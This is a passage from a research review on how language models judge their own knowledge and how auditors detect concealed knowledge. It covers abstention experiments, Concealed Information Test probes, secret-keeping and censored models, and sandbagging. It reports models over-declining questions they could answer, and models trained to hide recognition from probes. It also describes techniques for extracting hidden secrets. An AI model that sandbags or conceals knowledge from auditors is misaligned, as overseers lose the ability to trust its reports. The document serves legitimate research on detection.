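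GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of questions in the forced test. In the free test it was right on 30.0%, wrong on 13.4%, and declined to answer 56.6%. Of the answers it gave in the free test, 69.1% were right, only slightly more than in the forced test. Assuming it would otherwise have answered as it did in the forced test, about 60% of the answers it held back were right. Some of those would have been guesses, helped by implausible options such as "Golden Gate" for the winner of an engineering award. Still, GPT-4o held back far more right answers than Koriat and Goldsmith's participants did, for a much smaller gain in accuracy.

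Poor monitoring doesn't explain this. GPT-4o's probability for its chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.90. If that held for these questions, GPT-4o could have answered only the 43.4% with the highest probability and got at least 81% of them right. It did tend to decline when this probability was below an estimated threshold of 77%, and the probability predicted its decisions far better than question difficulty did. But the relationship was loose, so GPT-4o left unused much of the information that could have guided its decisions.

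The instructions for the free test warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. A model that believed this would have good reason to be less confident in every option, so the 77% threshold may reflect that false belief as well as caution.

To test whether confidence affects the decision to answer, Kumaran and colleagues used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's hidden states as it runs. They took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on high- and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted it. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its answers were right 59.2% of the time in the first case and 53.7% in the second, which implies that about half of the extra answers were right.

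This shows that the hidden states affect the decision to answer, but it is weaker evidence that confidence does. The researchers defined high-confidence questions as those where the best option's probability was furthest above the probability of declining. The direction they found may therefore partly represent a readiness to answer, separate from any estimate of being right.

### Instructions to answer only when confident

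*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether developers can set the threshold directly in the prompt, using 12 versions of open models with 3–8 billion parameters. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for declining, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

With *t* at 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in *t* lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make the models decline more often.

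Comparing a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds is a stricter test. If a model declines a question when the threshold is 0.5 but answers it when the threshold is 0.9, no fixed level of confidence can explain both decisions. Such reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case. As Moon notes, the stated threshold might change the model's confidence.

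Moon also removed the need for self-assessment by telling the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so they failed to apply the threshold even when given the number to compare with it.

A simple program did better at some thresholds. It took each model's answer from a forced test and the model's own probability that the answer was correct, then corrected that probability using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7%, so they had withheld many answers that were more likely right than wrong. But the program needs suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another about more obscure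 subjects, it scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every question would have.

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but not reliably. Moon reports that in the last part of Kumaran and colleagues' study, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. Since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, it should have answered them all. Format also matters. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that offering "Unknown" as an option made models decline questions they could answer.

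### Models' judgements of their own knowledge

A model's "I don't know" is evidence of ignorance only if the model can tell what it knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. A hit is a "yes" about a question the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is a "yes" about one it gets wrong. The hit rates, false-alarm rates and criteria below are calculated from the study's percentages.

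| Model | Right answers | Agreement | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 | −1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.95 | −0.54 |

Agreement is the share of questions where the model's "yes" or "no" matched its actual success. Gemini had the highest agreement but the lowest sensitivity, because it said "yes" to nearly everything and was usually right. A model that always said "yes" would have had higher agreement than any of these three.

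When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 82% of the questions whose answers it said it did not know, and GPT 5.2 correctly answered 54%. Either model saying that it does not know an answer is therefore weak evidence that it has not stored the fact.

Training can improve this kind of judgement. Park and colleagues rewarded small open-weight models for answering correctly and for predicting their own success. The d′ of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02. Like the probes discussed earlier, the model might have learned only which questions are hard. To reduce that possibility, the researchers taught another model invented facts and then trained it to judge its knowledge of ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which suggests some of the improvement reflects what the model itself knew.

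Moon's training experiment had a less encouraging result. A version of OLMo 3 learned to decline some questions, but it chose them no better than a control version trained on another model's successes and failures. Moon concludes that the first version had learned which questions are difficult in general.

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected a feeling-of-knowing score before the model began each problem and a confidence score after it finished. In nine models, both scores predicted success, but the models did not consistently think longer about problems they rated as doubtful. The researchers then built a program that used the two scores to decide when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again. Accuracy on three sets of hard problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem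 and combining them reached only 53.7%, so the scores helped direct extra attempts to the problems where they were useful.

These scores differ from Hart's measure because Hart asked people about answers they had just failed to recall, while Cao and colleagues asked about every problem in advance. To replicate Hart's method with a model, researchers would keep only the questions it had failed, ask whether it would recognise each answer, and then give it the options. Accurate predictions would link the model's self-assessment to stored facts that it could not retrieve.

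### Answers that rank the texts backwards

In the examples so far, the models' decisions used too little of the available information. Laubrock found cases in which models used it in the wrong direction. In the study, six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions judged three collections of German texts by people and AI models: short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

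Linear probes on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance, and some were well below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means it favored the answer "AI" more strongly for a random AI text than for a random human text only about 24% of the time.

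A bias towards one answer cannot produce this reversed ranking. Suppose a human text scores 3 for "AI" and an AI text scores 1. Subtracting 5 from both gives −2 and −4. The model now calls both human but still ranks the human text as more AI-like. Like the pairwise measure in *Inside-Out*, d′ here depends only on the order, which a constant bias cannot change.

The cause must therefore be something that affects different texts differently. In the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in that collection used more verbs. This rule of thumb can work for one kind of text and fail for another. A probe trained on newspaper segments also ranked the chats backwards, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma models. A model can therefore score below chance without correctly identifying the author and then reversing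 its answer. The probes also do not show that the models had identified who wrote each text, since classifiers that only counted words did at least as well.

Post-training affected different judgements in opposite directions, as these values of d′ for the models' answers illustrate.

| Judgement | Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of newspaper segments | Qwen3 8B | −0.36 | −1.01 |
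| Author of textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Author of chat messages | OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.28 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |

On authorship, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. The size of the change depended on the wording of the question, and d′ fell with all three of Laubrock's wordings in only eight comparisons. The average decline is therefore better established than the decline in any one model.

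Probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," in every base model, but several of those models answered badly. Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements without "not". In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this probe ranked false negated statements above true ones. These two models may have answered badly because they seem to have tracked whether the city and country belonged together while ignoring the negation. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, corrected their answers.

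To locate the changes, Laubrock copied hidden states between base and post-trained versions of the same model. From about the middle of the network onwards, copying the states at the words after the text, where the prompt asks for an answer, transferred most or all of the change. Copying the states at the words of the text itself mattered in some earlier layers but transferred little or nothing in these later ones. Post-training had thus mainly changed how the models used information about the text to reach an answer.

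What fine-tuning teaches a model depends on the examples. The fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of true-or-false judgements, but a search found none about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary training data plus about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. Its d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. On the chats it fell to −0.58, because features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing there.

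### Whether an instruction moves only the threshold

Experiments on people often shift the criterion with rewards or by announcing how common the signal will be. The method assumes that this leaves the evidence alone. Laubrock tested the assumption by telling models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, an ideal judge would change its log odds for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

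The base models moved by only 0.18–1.40. Five of the six post-trained models moved too far, by 3.67–10.93, and by different amounts for different texts. Sensitivity stayed roughly constant, as assumed. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to measure both the criterion and d′ properly, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three, so small differences in d′ between prompts are not safe evidence of a difference in ability.

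Cacioli tested whether sampling temperature could serve as a purer control. Temperature sets how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has a raw score sᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T).

Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens but doesn't change the raw scores for a given text. Cacioli therefore predicted that temperature would move the criterion without changing sensitivity. To test this, Cacioli had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total, and used the average log probability of the tokens in each answer as the evidence.

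As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved as expected, but, contrary to the prediction, the AUC also rose, by between 0.07 and 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable. Llama-3-8B's base version answered 59.2% of the trivia questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest.

Changing a model's temperature can't separate caution from knowledge the way changing the reward can for people, because temperature changes the answers themselves. In a hearing test, a cautious listener and a bold one hear the same tone. A model at a higher temperature often produces a different answer, so the experimenter is comparing a different set of right and wrong answers, with their probabilities spread more widely.

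An instruction to be cautious also failed to shift the criterion without affecting sensitivity. It made the two post-trained models decline 8–11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity by 0.11–0.25, but barely changed their criteria. A prompt that encourages or discourages answering can therefore change how well a model performs, so researchers need to measure both sensitivity and criterion under each prompt.

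### What counts as evidence in a model

The evidence is a theoretical quantity that nobody observes directly in people, but researchers can record many numbers in a model that might serve as this evidence. Those numbers are inconsistent with one another.

Cacioli chose the probability of the answer, which partly measures fluency. When Cacioli compared correct answers with wrong answers generated by the same model, the correct ones were generally no more probable, and d′ was close to 0. Against wrong answers picked at random, d′ was between 1.7 and 3.4. The model's own errors were hard to distinguish from correct answers because a model tends to generate answers to which it assigns high probability, and wording can affect that probability more than truth does. A model's measured sensitivity therefore depends on which wrong answers the researcher uses.

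Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the evidence outside the model. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in a physical situation. The state of an object is a number *v*, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes it by *m*. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the object to the goal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

A very dry room has a state of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is "yes". An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 takes the room to −5, so ΔU is −3 and the right answer is "no". For each model, the researchers plotted the share of "yes" answers against ΔU and fitted a curve. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the point where the curve crosses one half measures the criterion.

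Of the 21 models whose criterion could be measured well with thinking switched off, 18 were too reluctant to act. Sensitivity generally increased with model size within a family, while the criterion depended more on the particular model. Two versions of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had criteria on opposite sides of zero.

Some of this reluctance was a preference for the word "No". To measure it, the researchers also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means the model should act. A preference for "No" makes a model look more reluctant on the normal question and less reluctant on the reversed one. If a model's criterion is 3.5 on the normal question and −2.5 on the reversed one, its reluctance to act is the average, 0.5, and its preference for "No" is half the difference, 3. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the preference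 for "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still reluctant with that preference removed.

Dong and colleagues then changed the criterion through training. They steered four models towards acting and trained an unsteered copy of each to imitate the steered version. Qwen3-8B's criterion moved from 2.33 to −2.11, and its accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. None of the four showed a significant change in sensitivity, although for two of them the data could not rule out a meaningful one. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity, and accuracy rose by 17–24 percentage points. Lowering the criterion can recover only the correct actions that a stricter one prevented, while higher sensitivity allows a model both to act wrongly less often and to miss fewer cases where it should act.

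The trained shift carried over to six other tests, and accuracy generally rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and fell where it had been too ready. But a model's original criterion on the tool questions did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests (the correlation was −0.01 on When2Call). So researchers can't measure a model's caution on one task and use it to correct its scores on another.

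## Detecting an answer that is known and concealed

Asking someone how confident they are only helps if they answer honestly. A criminal suspect has good reason not to, and a model might too if scoring too well would lead to restrictions on it. Forensic psychologists therefore developed a test of whether a person recognizes something, regardless of what they say.

### A true detail among decoys

David Lykken introduced the test now called the Concealed Information Test in *The GSR in the Detection of Guilt* (1959; reprinted in the American Polygraph Association's journal, 1978). The examiner chooses a detail that only the culprit should know and reads it out among several decoys while measuring a bodily response. *It's a match!?* gives the example of a bank robber who escaped by car. The examiner asks whether the culprit fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. The robber recognises "car" and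 should respond to it more strongly than to the decoys, while an innocent person has no reason to.

Lykken assigned 49 male students at random to commit two mock crimes, one of them, or neither. For the "murder", a student lost a hand of poker to an assistant, pretended to kill the assistant, and hid the weapon in a desk drawer. For the "theft", a student waited for a woman to leave her office, erased his own name from her desk calendar, and hid a stolen object, such as a watch, in a locker.

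An interrogator who did not know what each student had done then asked six questions about each crime, with an average of about five options per question. The students listened without replying while electrodes measured their galvanic skin response (GSR), a brief change in the skin's electrical properties. To make the session more stressful, they also received electric shocks, supposedly for guilty responses but actually at fixed points.

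A question scored 2 points if the true detail produced the largest response, 1 if it produced the second largest, and 0 otherwise. Lykken classed a student as guilty if his total was above 6 out of 12. This rule gave the correct result in 44 of the 50 interrogations about a crime the student had committed and in all 48 about a crime he had not. Many of the "murderers" said afterwards that they had not noticed some of the details, such as a chess set in the room.

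Asking several questions protects innocent people. If each of ten questions has five options, and an innocent person is equally likely to respond most strongly to any of them, the probability that the true detail comes first on at least *k* questions is

P(k or more) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 10.

That is 3.3% for five or more questions and 0.6% for six or more. Lykken estimated that his own test, which had six questions and also gave points for second place, would misclassify about one innocent person in 50. Under the same assumptions, the correct figure is about one in 13, so he was probably somewhat lucky to classify every innocent student correctly.

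### Recognition instead of deceit

The Control Questions Technique, the most common method in the United States, looks for signs of deceit when a suspect answers direct questions such as "Did you do it?" Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, explains why most researchers reject it. No bodily response is unique to lying, and an honest suspect may find the question just as stressful as a guilty one. The Concealed Information Test compares each person's responses with one another rather than looking for signs of lying, so general nervousness matters much less.

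The test works only if someone who doesn't know the true detail would find the decoys equally plausible. If the question is what a thief took from a jewellery shop, "a gold watch" would stand out among "a piano" and "a lawnmower". The detail must also not have leaked through newspapers or police officers. In two experiments that tested people straight after a mock crime, innocent people who had learned the details responded like guilty ones.

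The test also works only if the culprit noticed the detail and still remembers it. When researchers waited one or two weeks before testing, people had forgotten some minor details, such as a picture on the wall, and no longer responded to them. The lack of a response is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a response is of knowledge.

Laboratory results are strong. In a meta-analysis reported by Ben-Shakhar, people who knew the concealed answer differed from those who didn't by an average of 1.73 standard deviations in skin responses and 2.55 in a brain signal called the P300. But only two published studies had used real criminal cases. In those studies, the test wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects and missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. Examiners had asked only about two questions per case, which may explain many of the misses. People can also cheat by biting their tongue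 or recalling an exciting memory when they hear a decoy.

Japanese police run about 5,000 of these tests a year, usually with five questions, each repeated five times. But Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026) point out in *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* that almost all the evidence for the test comes from young, healthy students.

### The same test inside a language model

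Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the Concealed Information Test to AI. Despite the title, the method tests for recognition, not lying. It gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the hidden state at the last token of each option. These hidden states replace the skin response measured in people.

To find out what recognition looks like in a particular model, Dingeto starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, the method subtracts the average hidden state of the decoys from the hidden state of the correct option. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction *w*:

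w = average of (x_correct − average of x_decoys).

Each option *j* in a new question then gets a score for how far its hidden state *x_j* points in that direction:

r_j = x_j · w.

The method treats the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises. Suppose that, for the Boardwalk question, "The Stone Roses" scores 0.3, "The Smiths" 0.2, "Oasis" 1.1 and "Joy Division" 0.4. The method then picks "Oasis", even if the model outputs "The Smiths".

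The method needs little training data. In Gemma-2-9B, a direction fitted on 10 questions identified the hidden answer 82% of the time, and using up to 160 questions made little difference. Dingeto always tested the direction on questions not used to fit it. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and almost disappeared near the output.

In the main experiment, Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70–0.87, depending on the model. Balanced accuracy averages over the positions of the right answer, so favouring one position does not raise it. On questions whose answers the models did not know, accuracy was 0.28–0.40, compared with 0.25 for chance. Dingeto also tested models that concealed their knowledge because of other kinds of training.

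| Form of concealment | Accuracy on concealed answers | Accuracy on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, eight models | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Training to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locking | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |

A password-locked model shows its ability only when the prompt contains a password. Circuit-breaking is training that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics. Other researchers had built the models in the last two rows, so Dingeto could not have designed them to suit the method. The weakest result came from the model that imitated a weaker one, which Dingeto describes as the more naturalistic of the two trained versions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.85–0.93, which excludes this result.

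### What the controls rule out

A probe can appear to read a model's knowledge when it is only reading the model's output. If a model lies on a two-option question, the right answer is the option it did not give. Dingeto showed that a probe could reach an accuracy of 0.985 on two-option questions by reversing the output in this way. Its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The recognition method passed the same test, and its questions had more than two options, so reversing the output would not reveal the answer.

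Another control checks Lykken's condition that the decoys must look plausible to someone who doesn't know the answer. Dingeto tried to pick the right option from the text alone. On the general-knowledge questions, this had an accuracy of only 0.30, compared with 0.82 for recognition, so the decoys were plausible enough. On open trivia questions, where the candidates came from the model's own answers, accuracy was 0.68 from the text alone and 0.74 from recognition. Recognition added little there because the right answers already stood out.

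Dingeto also checked whether the direction affects what the model says. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. The model can therefore use the information, though it may not normally rely on it.

The source of the knowledge matters less in testing models than in the human test. Police need to know whether a suspect learned a detail at the scene or from a newspaper. Someone testing a model for dangerous knowledge usually doesn't mind where the model learned it, as long as the prompt doesn't give the answer away.

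As in Lykken's test, several questions together give much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the method picks the right option on 85% of questions whose answers the model is concealing and 30% of questions whose answers it doesn't know, and that the questions are independent. The method would then pick the right option on at least seven of ten questions 95% of the time if the model knew the answers, but only about 1% of the time if it didn't. This requires an answer key, which anyone running a multiple-choice test already has.

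Without an answer key, Dingeto subtracts the recognition score of the option the model chose from the highest recognition score. In the Boardwalk example, the difference is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and a large difference suggests concealment. Distinguishing concealment from ignorance this way is harder than finding the right answer. For the model with the trigger, the AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outward behaviour. For the password-locked model, the AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the behavioural detector. For the circuit-broken model, the behavioural detector did slightly better, with 0.86 against 0.85.

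Models can also learn countermeasures. Dingeto trained a model to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present, and to hide any sign of recognition. With the trigger, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly. Without it, the method's accuracy was 0.34, about the same as on unknown questions, and more powerful probes did no better. The model had learned to remove its response to the correct answer, whereas people who bite their tongue during such a test add false responses to the decoys. The test is therefore useful only for models that have had no such training.

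### Unlearning as a control for missing knowledge

Dingeto used unlearning, further training meant to remove selected knowledge from a model, to show that recognition disappears when knowledge does. One method, RMU, alters the hidden states a model produces on the chosen topic. Another, NPO, trains the model to avoid its original answers.

After RMU, recognition in Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on biology questions fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and 0.38 after NPO. The drop was smaller in Zephyr-7B, from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO.

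These results do not show that the models had lost the facts. RMU deliberately disrupts the hidden states that the test reads, so recognition could disappear even if the parameters still stored the knowledge. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, but acknowledges that a little further training can bring some of it back.

Unlearning one subject also lowered recognition in others. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity questions, but it fell in biology too, from 0.91 to 0.68, and in chemistry, from 0.76 to 0.51. Dingeto calls the effect subject-specific, which is only partly true.

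Lykken's innocent students are a better control because they had never seen the crime. The nearest equivalent for a model would be invented facts, such as the ones Davidson and colleagues used to study how knowledge forms. Researchers could run the recognition test before and after teaching a model those facts, then train it to hide them. They would know when the model didn't know the facts and when it was hiding them.

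### Models trained to keep a secret

The recognition test needs a list of possible answers. Often an auditor has no such list and must get the model to reveal its knowledge, or find it in the hidden states. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model on which to practise:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
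- The Secret Side Constraint model follows a coded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what the instruction says.
- The User Gender model gives advice that suits either a man or a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender.

All three models did much better than the originals on tasks that required the secret, so they had learned to use it. Cywiński and colleagues then gave the output of various elicitation techniques to a smaller AI model, the auditor, and had it guess the secret.

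The most successful techniques started the assistant's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model continue, or had the model write the user's next message. The second approach assumes that training taught the model to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. These techniques led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. They were much less effective on the Taboo model, whose training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, though asking for the word in another language helped.

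Techniques that read hidden states also helped, but less. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer would predict if the model stopped there, and a sparse autoencoder splits hidden states into features that people can try to interpret. These techniques improved the auditor's guesses in most cases when it saw ordinary conversations. The same information from the original models, which had not been trained on the secret, generally did not help, so the signal came from the secret.

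Both techniques did worse when someone asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not appear in its hidden states. The Concealed Information Test avoids this problem by showing the model the true answer, which can act as a retrieval cue.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained one model to answer plain-language questions about another's hidden states. Tested on the same kinds of secret-keeping model, it identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading hidden states. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that Taboo models with stricter training refused much more often, but notes that refusing to say a word does not mean the word is absent from the hidden states.

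### Models that censor political topics

When researchers train a model to keep a secret, they know what it is hiding, but its concealment may differ from concealment that arises in other ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese open-weight models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. These models often refuse, change the subject or say something false when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have stored the facts.

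The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 topics with another model's help and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The final test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. They took the facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and checked them with a different model. For example, an answer about how people in China remember the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests could mention candles or the image of Tank Man.

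Across ten answers per question, the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated topics, it revealed 73%. The fine-tuning data did not mention the censored topics, so the model must already have stored the additional facts. But the 47-point gain reflects more than concealment, because an honest answer can also leave out many of the listed facts, and a longer or better organised one will include more of them.

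Other successful techniques had little to do with honesty. Adding sixteen example questions and answers to the prompt made the models much more truthful, but much of that gain also appeared when the examples were ordinary conversations. In another technique, the model continued a document comparing a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI" instead of using the usual chat format. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of these methods work by weakening the model's ability to hide information. These two techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique removed all the false answers.

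The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When told that its answer came from another model, a censored model judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking a model to confess to its own errors was less reliable, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

### Trained and naturally arising concealment

The two sets of experiments disagree about which techniques work.

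| Technique | Models trained to keep a secret | Censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant's reply | Very effective in two of three cases | Revealed more true facts |
| Having the model write the user's message | Very effective in two of three cases | Made answers less honest |
| Filling the prompt with examples | Ineffective | One of the best techniques |
| Sparse autoencoders | Helped in most cases | No clear benefit |

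Having the model write the user's message failed on the censored models. The smaller one usually stopped after a few words, while Qwen3-32B finished the user's message and then wrote another censored reply. The method may have worked better on the models trained to keep a secret because their training had taught them to withhold it only when writing as the assistant.

Small training sets can also make a secret unrealistically easy to find. In an early version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on conversations about the secret, and techniques that read hidden states did very well on the Taboo model. The researchers suspected that the secret had affected the hidden states on every topic. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, these techniques' advantage shrank.

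Censored models are more realistic, but no one outside the developer knows exactly what they learned. A model may have stored both the official account of an event and the one in foreign newspapers. Davidson and colleagues found that models often confirm both the old and the new version of a changed fact. If a prompt about an "Unbiased AI" brings out the foreign account, the model may simply be giving the version that suits the context.

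### Concealment in larger models

Someone testing a model may not know which topic it is hiding. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, looked for traces of concealment in text on unrelated subjects. They made models hide what they knew about one of five topics, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. They then had the models write short stories and tested whether a classifier could distinguish these from stories by the original models.

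On models fine-tuned to conceal what they knew, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time, even for models and topics it had not been trained on. But the fine-tuned models also wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. The classifier had probably learned to detect this damage, and a developer could avoid it by training a model more carefully.

Concealment was harder to detect when it came from an instruction in the prompt than when it came from fine-tuning. For models with 7–12 billion parameters, the classifier was at most 73% accurate when trained on text from the same model, and it usually failed on new models and topics. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it did no better than chance even when trained on text from the same model. Within the Qwen3 family, detection was less accurate for larger models. Ten graduate students who judged stories from an 8-billion-parameter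 model were right 64% of the time for concealment by prompt and 70% for concealment by fine-tuning.

Ashok and colleagues' results support the claim that a capable model can follow an instruction not to discuss athletes without changing how it writes a story about dragons, so the story may contain nothing to detect. They draw a broader conclusion, that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. But their experiment did not test whether larger models hide knowledge better when someone asks about the topic, or whether the models' hidden states still show recognition. The results do suggest that auditors should not expect a large model's ordinary writing to reveal what it is hiding.

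### From recognition to concealment

A model that recognises an answer on a test may not be hiding it. Ben-Shakhar makes the same point about people, who may know about a crime without being guilty or deceptive. In a model, failed retrieval can produce a wrong answer and a strong recognition signal, just as concealment can.

A detector that treated every mismatch between recognition and output as concealment would flag honest models. In *Inside-Out*, the probe ranked some answers first that the models never produced, although no one had told those models to hide anything. Dingeto found a similar gap in an honest model. On trivia questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, the recognition method picked the right answer 71% of the time, while choosing the model's most common answer was right 56% of the time.

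Dingeto's main experiments can't show how often this would happen. Dingeto counted a question as known only if the honest model answered it correctly with the options in every order. All other questions counted as unknown, including any whose answers the model had stored but could not reliably retrieve. A direct test would measure recognition on facts that pass Calderon and colleagues' storage test but that an honest model gets wrong. If the signal were as strong for these facts as for concealed answers, recognition alone could not distinguish concealment from failed retrieval.

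Lie detectors for models are meant to detect concealment more directly. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations to detect when a model says something it believes is false. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. The best probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUC of 0.995. Unlike a recognition test, such a probe does not reveal the right answer.

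A lie detector also needs examples in which researchers know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a false answer alone doesn't show that a model is lying, because the model may be mistaken. A model trained to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears may not be acting on any belief about the answer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: the conversation clearly supports it, the model had to learn it in training, or the model asserts it once the researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise. The third kind comes closest to showing concealment. If a model answers incorrectly when a high score would lead to restrictions, but reliably answers correctly when only that consequence is removed, ignorance and a general difficulty with retrieval are poor explanations for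 the wrong answer.

This comparison works only if the change removes the pressure without also helping the model retrieve the answer. Extra time to think, worked examples and fine-tuning may do both, so the gains in the censored models do not by themselves show whether the models were hiding facts or struggling to retrieve them. The kind of error is more informative, because a model that struggles to retrieve a fact should make varied errors. Asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always protected them.

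## Wrong answers given on purpose: scores below chance

A model that can't retrieve the answers to a multiple-choice test will still get some right by guessing, so a score near zero could mean that it knows the answers and is avoiding them. Forensic psychologists use such scores to identify people who feign memory loss. Whether the same method works on AI models depends on how they behave when they deliberately underperform.

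### Evidence that models underperform

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), an early demonstration, van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The models' scores fell on those tests but stayed about the same on general ones. The researchers also trained password-locked models.

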